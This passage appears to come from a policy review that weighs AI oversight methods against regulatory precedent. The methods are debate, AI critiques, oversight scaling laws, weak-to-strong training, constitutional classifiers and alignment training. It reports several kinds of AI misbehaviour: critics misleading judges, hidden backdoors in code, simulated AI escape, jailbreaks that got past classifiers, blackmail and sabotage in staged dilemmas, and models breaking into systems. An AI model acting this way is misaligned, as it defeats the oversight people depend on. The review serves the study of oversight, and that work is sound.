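In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge ruled. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept its gains. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when the researchers scored answers against the correct ones. Debate thus recovered about 45 per cent of the gap:

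(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The stability matters more than the two-point gain. A developer training a model on tasks without known answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so it needs a method that does not collapse if training runs too long.

The result depended on a word limit for the critic. Without one, critics wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of failure is likely unless developers restrict the players. They also found that debate protected a weakened judge less well, though another round of argument recovered part of the loss. Debate needed more training steps than the ordinary method to reach its best accuracy.

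In *Sierra Club v. Costle*, the court accepted a removal rate higher than the long-run results because engineers had explained which changes would produce it. Nobody can yet offer that kind of explanation for debate. Kenton and colleagues write that they lack a detailed account of why debate keeps the judge reliable, and they tested it only on mathematics. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

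### A single critique

A cheaper method is to have one AI model criticise another's work once and give the critique to the reviewer. OpenAI researchers found in 2022 that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise computer code. For errors that an AI system had made while writing the code, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. The model sometimes invented faults, but people working with it reported fewer imaginary ones than it did alone. Of the research on scalable oversight, this comes closest to the bank's arrangement, in which a second model looks for faults and an engineer decides.

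*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critiques with AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, using five pairs of stronger and weaker models. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a debate |
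|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A regulator could therefore consider a single critique as a separate system that costs less than debate.

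Elasky and colleagues offer a reason for the split. Critiques helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was no better than the judge at this. The judge also checked less when it had critiques to read. The share of its correct verdicts that included its own verification fell from 67–82 per cent to 16–31 per cent.

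This is the kind of finding the court asked for in *National Lime*, because it identifies a condition that affects performance. A regulator could restrict the class to systems where the critic beats the judge, and require developers to measure both before relying on the method. But five pairs are too few to establish the rule, and Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis. Programming puzzles are also shorter and more self-contained than changes to a bank's software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-release tests often overstate how useful an AI system will be, because they leave out the complexity of real work.

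A critique that helps someone judge an answer may not stop a model from learning to fool the judge. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, ready-made critics that did not train alongside the model did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. Standards for reviewing a system's output and for training the system would therefore need separate evidence, even if both used critiques.

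### What happens as the overseen model gets stronger?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how oversight changes with the difference in ability between the overseer and the AI being overseen. It used four games. In Debate, a judge tried to pick the true answer. In Backdoor Code, one model hid a harmful function in a program and another tried to find it. In Mafia, a party game, players tried to identify a secret killer. Wargames simulated an AI trying to escape from a company.

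They gave each model Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess, for its skill on each side of each game. If the overseer has rating O and its opponent has rating S, the overseer's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

With equal ratings, the chance of winning is 50 per cent. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, it is about 9 per cent. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

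In Debate, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters gained little, so a widening gap between debaters and judges did limited harm to oversight. In Backdoor Code, the attacking side gained more from greater ability, because stronger models were more likely to write harmful functions that worked at all, not because they hid them better. A regulator would want the ability to write working harmful functions measured separately from the ability to hide them, since a monitor that mainly benefits from attackers' incompetence will get worse as they improve.

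Engels and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If three stages each work 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain works only 73 per cent of the time. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these success rates:

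| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The paper mentions American safety limits for comparison, including a requirement that reactors suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. A rule modelled on section 111 would not set such a limit, so it could be based on a method that fails half the time if no better method existed.

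These percentages come from lines fitted to games between models now well out of date, so they are poor estimates for current systems. Debate's results also differed between sets of questions, and on one set more capable judges did barely better than less capable ones. The lasting contribution is a way to measure how an oversight method's success changes as models improve.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

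Weak-to-strong training addresses a different problem. Developers train models on examples that people have labelled as good or bad, but people may be unable to label the work of a much more capable system correctly. Researchers simulate this situation by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The strong model might copy the weaker model's mistakes, or it might learn the task the labels were meant to teach and outperform the weaker model.

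Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI reported the best-known results in 2023. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and their best version performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. Weak labels worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what developers need for alignment. Researchers usually report how much of the gap between the weak and strong models a method recovers. If the weak model scores 60 per cent, and the strong model scores 80 with correct labels and 70 with weak labels, the method has recovered half the gap.

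Later work has refined weak-to-strong generalization but has not tested it far beyond standard tests. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds a classifier that estimates whether the strong model already knows an answer, so that training can avoid relying on a weak label when it does. A classifier trained on one set of science questions worked to some degree on reading, common sense and mathematics. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a mathematical analysis of simplified networks, leaves open whether the strong model still performs as well on tasks outside the training target. If it lost other abilities, a regulator would have to weigh that side effect.

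A regulator would struggle to turn these results into a limit. The share of the gap recovered measures how well training worked compared with training on perfect labels, not how often the finished model does something harmful. Researchers can calculate it only when they know the right answers, but the method is meant for tasks where nobody knows them. The results justify further research, but they do not yet describe a system whose performance level other developers could match.

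### Classifiers that run on real traffic

Constitutional classifiers have the narrower purpose of stopping jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to make a model give information it should withhold. Anthropic writes a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden subjects, uses AI models to generate many examples of each, and trains classifiers on those examples to recognise and block forbidden material. The classifiers oversee what users get out of a model, so they would not catch a coding system that damaged a bank's software on its own initiative.

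Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. In a public trial, 339 experienced participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to break the system. One found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that obtained detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

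Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained this version to block information about chemical weapons. The rise in refusals is an average across all users, so the rate could be higher among chemists, whose questions come closest to the forbidden subject. A regulator could check for this and, if necessary, set a separate limit for scientific users, as EPA does for different kinds of industrial plants. In tests of an earlier prototype, the researchers found a software error that let some text reach testers after the classifier had flagged it, so a developer would have to test the whole installation, not just the classifier.

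The current version uses two stages. A probe that needs very little computing power monitors the model's internal activity as it writes, and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier that examines both the request and the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long "shadow deployment" on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025, in which the system scored traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 per cent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1 per cent to the computing required.

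Anthropic describes the new refusal rate as an 87 per cent drop from the original system. In the paper, the drop is just under a third, measured against a version of the older design that refused 0.073 per cent of real traffic. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.036 and 0.038 per cent, but needed far more computing power.

The evidence on misses is weaker than the evidence on cost. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one high-risk weakness, which the researchers define as an attack that works on more than five of the eight forbidden questions. On the older design, they found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up between three and four weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The new system is therefore probably better, but these results do not prove it. The calculation also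 treats every attempt as independent, although testers learn from their failures and try variations on the same idea. For one of the intermediate designs, testers in the main programme found no technique that drew fully detailed answers to every question, but experts outside the programme did.

Counts of missed attacks in tests do not show what share of future attacks will succeed, because attackers choose their methods after seeing the defence. The regulator could limit misses against a fixed set of attacks, though that set would soon go out of date, or it could require the defence to withstand a given number of hours of expert attack. The second option is closer to a work practice standard than to an emission limit.

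The record also has to apply to other models and companies. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a first filter that takes little compute, followed by one that takes more, so at least one competitor can use the general design. But Anthropic keeps some details secret for security reasons, and a classifier's refusal rate depends on which subjects the developer forbids. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, a later model, by about 85 per cent because they were stopping too many legitimate requests. A developer that met a refusal limit with one model could therefore exceed it with the next.

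Even so, a regulator could reasonably call two-stage classifiers demonstrated for blocking weapons-related requests to chat systems. The D.C. Circuit accepted single installations as evidence in the early 1970s, and this classifier system has handled commercial volumes at a known and modest cost. The regulator would find it harder to show that every frontier developer could achieve a particular miss rate.

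### Alignment training that carries over

Developers also try to train models to behave well, so that a monitor has less to catch. They cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so the training is useful only if it generalises to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic with staged dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

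Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in similar dilemmas cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons cut it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of those cut it to about 1 per cent.

In another set of examples, the model gave careful advice to a user who described an ethical problem, rather than facing a temptation itself. Training on these examples achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens, or word fragments, as training on the dilemmas had with about 85 million. The two kinds of training differed most in a broader automated audit of many forms of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas improved the score on dilemmas but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while training on advice also gave the best overall audit result.

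Anthropic has some evidence of this from its products. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas, and the model almost stopped blackmailing people in tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first production model to use the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues also changed other parts of the training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the advice examples. They say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods will work as models grow.

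If a regulator published the dilemmas it would use to test models, a developer could train on them and pass without making its model much safer. Unlike EPA, an AI regulator might have to publish its method and past results but keep the next set of dilemmas secret.

The method would also be hard to define precisely enough for others to copy. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. A company that copied another's final training examples might therefore get a different result.

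Kutasov and colleagues do not think these methods are enough by themselves to align a model. For example, they do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed scoring if other parts of its training encourage it. They also say that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests in 2026, so low rates of misbehaviour in staged dilemmas do not rule out serious misbehaviour elsewhere. Those low rates are even weaker evidence if the model recognises the dilemmas as tests.

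### The methods compared

The table applies the elements of the test to each method. "Real use" means operation on a developer's products or live traffic.

| Element | Debate | Single AI critique | Weak-to-strong training | Constitutional classifiers | Alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined method | Yes, but small changes such as word limits matter | Yes | Several competing versions | Design published, some details secret | Examples described, but earlier training changes their effect |
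| Measured outcome | Judge's accuracy on known answers | Misses and false alarms on known answers | Share of a performance gap, not a miss rate | Refusals on real traffic, misses in staged attacks | Misbehaviour in staged dilemmas and audits |
| Range of tests | Reading, science, mathematics | Summaries, code, logic puzzles | Mostly standard question sets | Weapons-related requests | Three kinds of dilemma and a broader audit |
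| Real use | None in these experiments | None in these experiments | None in these experiments | One month of scoring live traffic | Anthropic's production models since Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Cost | Extra training steps, or up to 600 words to read per decision | One critique to write and check | Possible loss of other abilities | About 1% more computing, 0.05% of queries flagged | As little as 3 million tokens of examples |
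| Level others can reach | Unclear, results differ between judges | Plausible where the critic beats the judge | Not shown | Similar design at OpenAI, no common miss rate | Not shown outside Anthropic |
| Stronger models | Success falls as the gap grows | Depends on the critic staying ahead of the judge | Open question | Needs new tests for each model | No systematic evidence |
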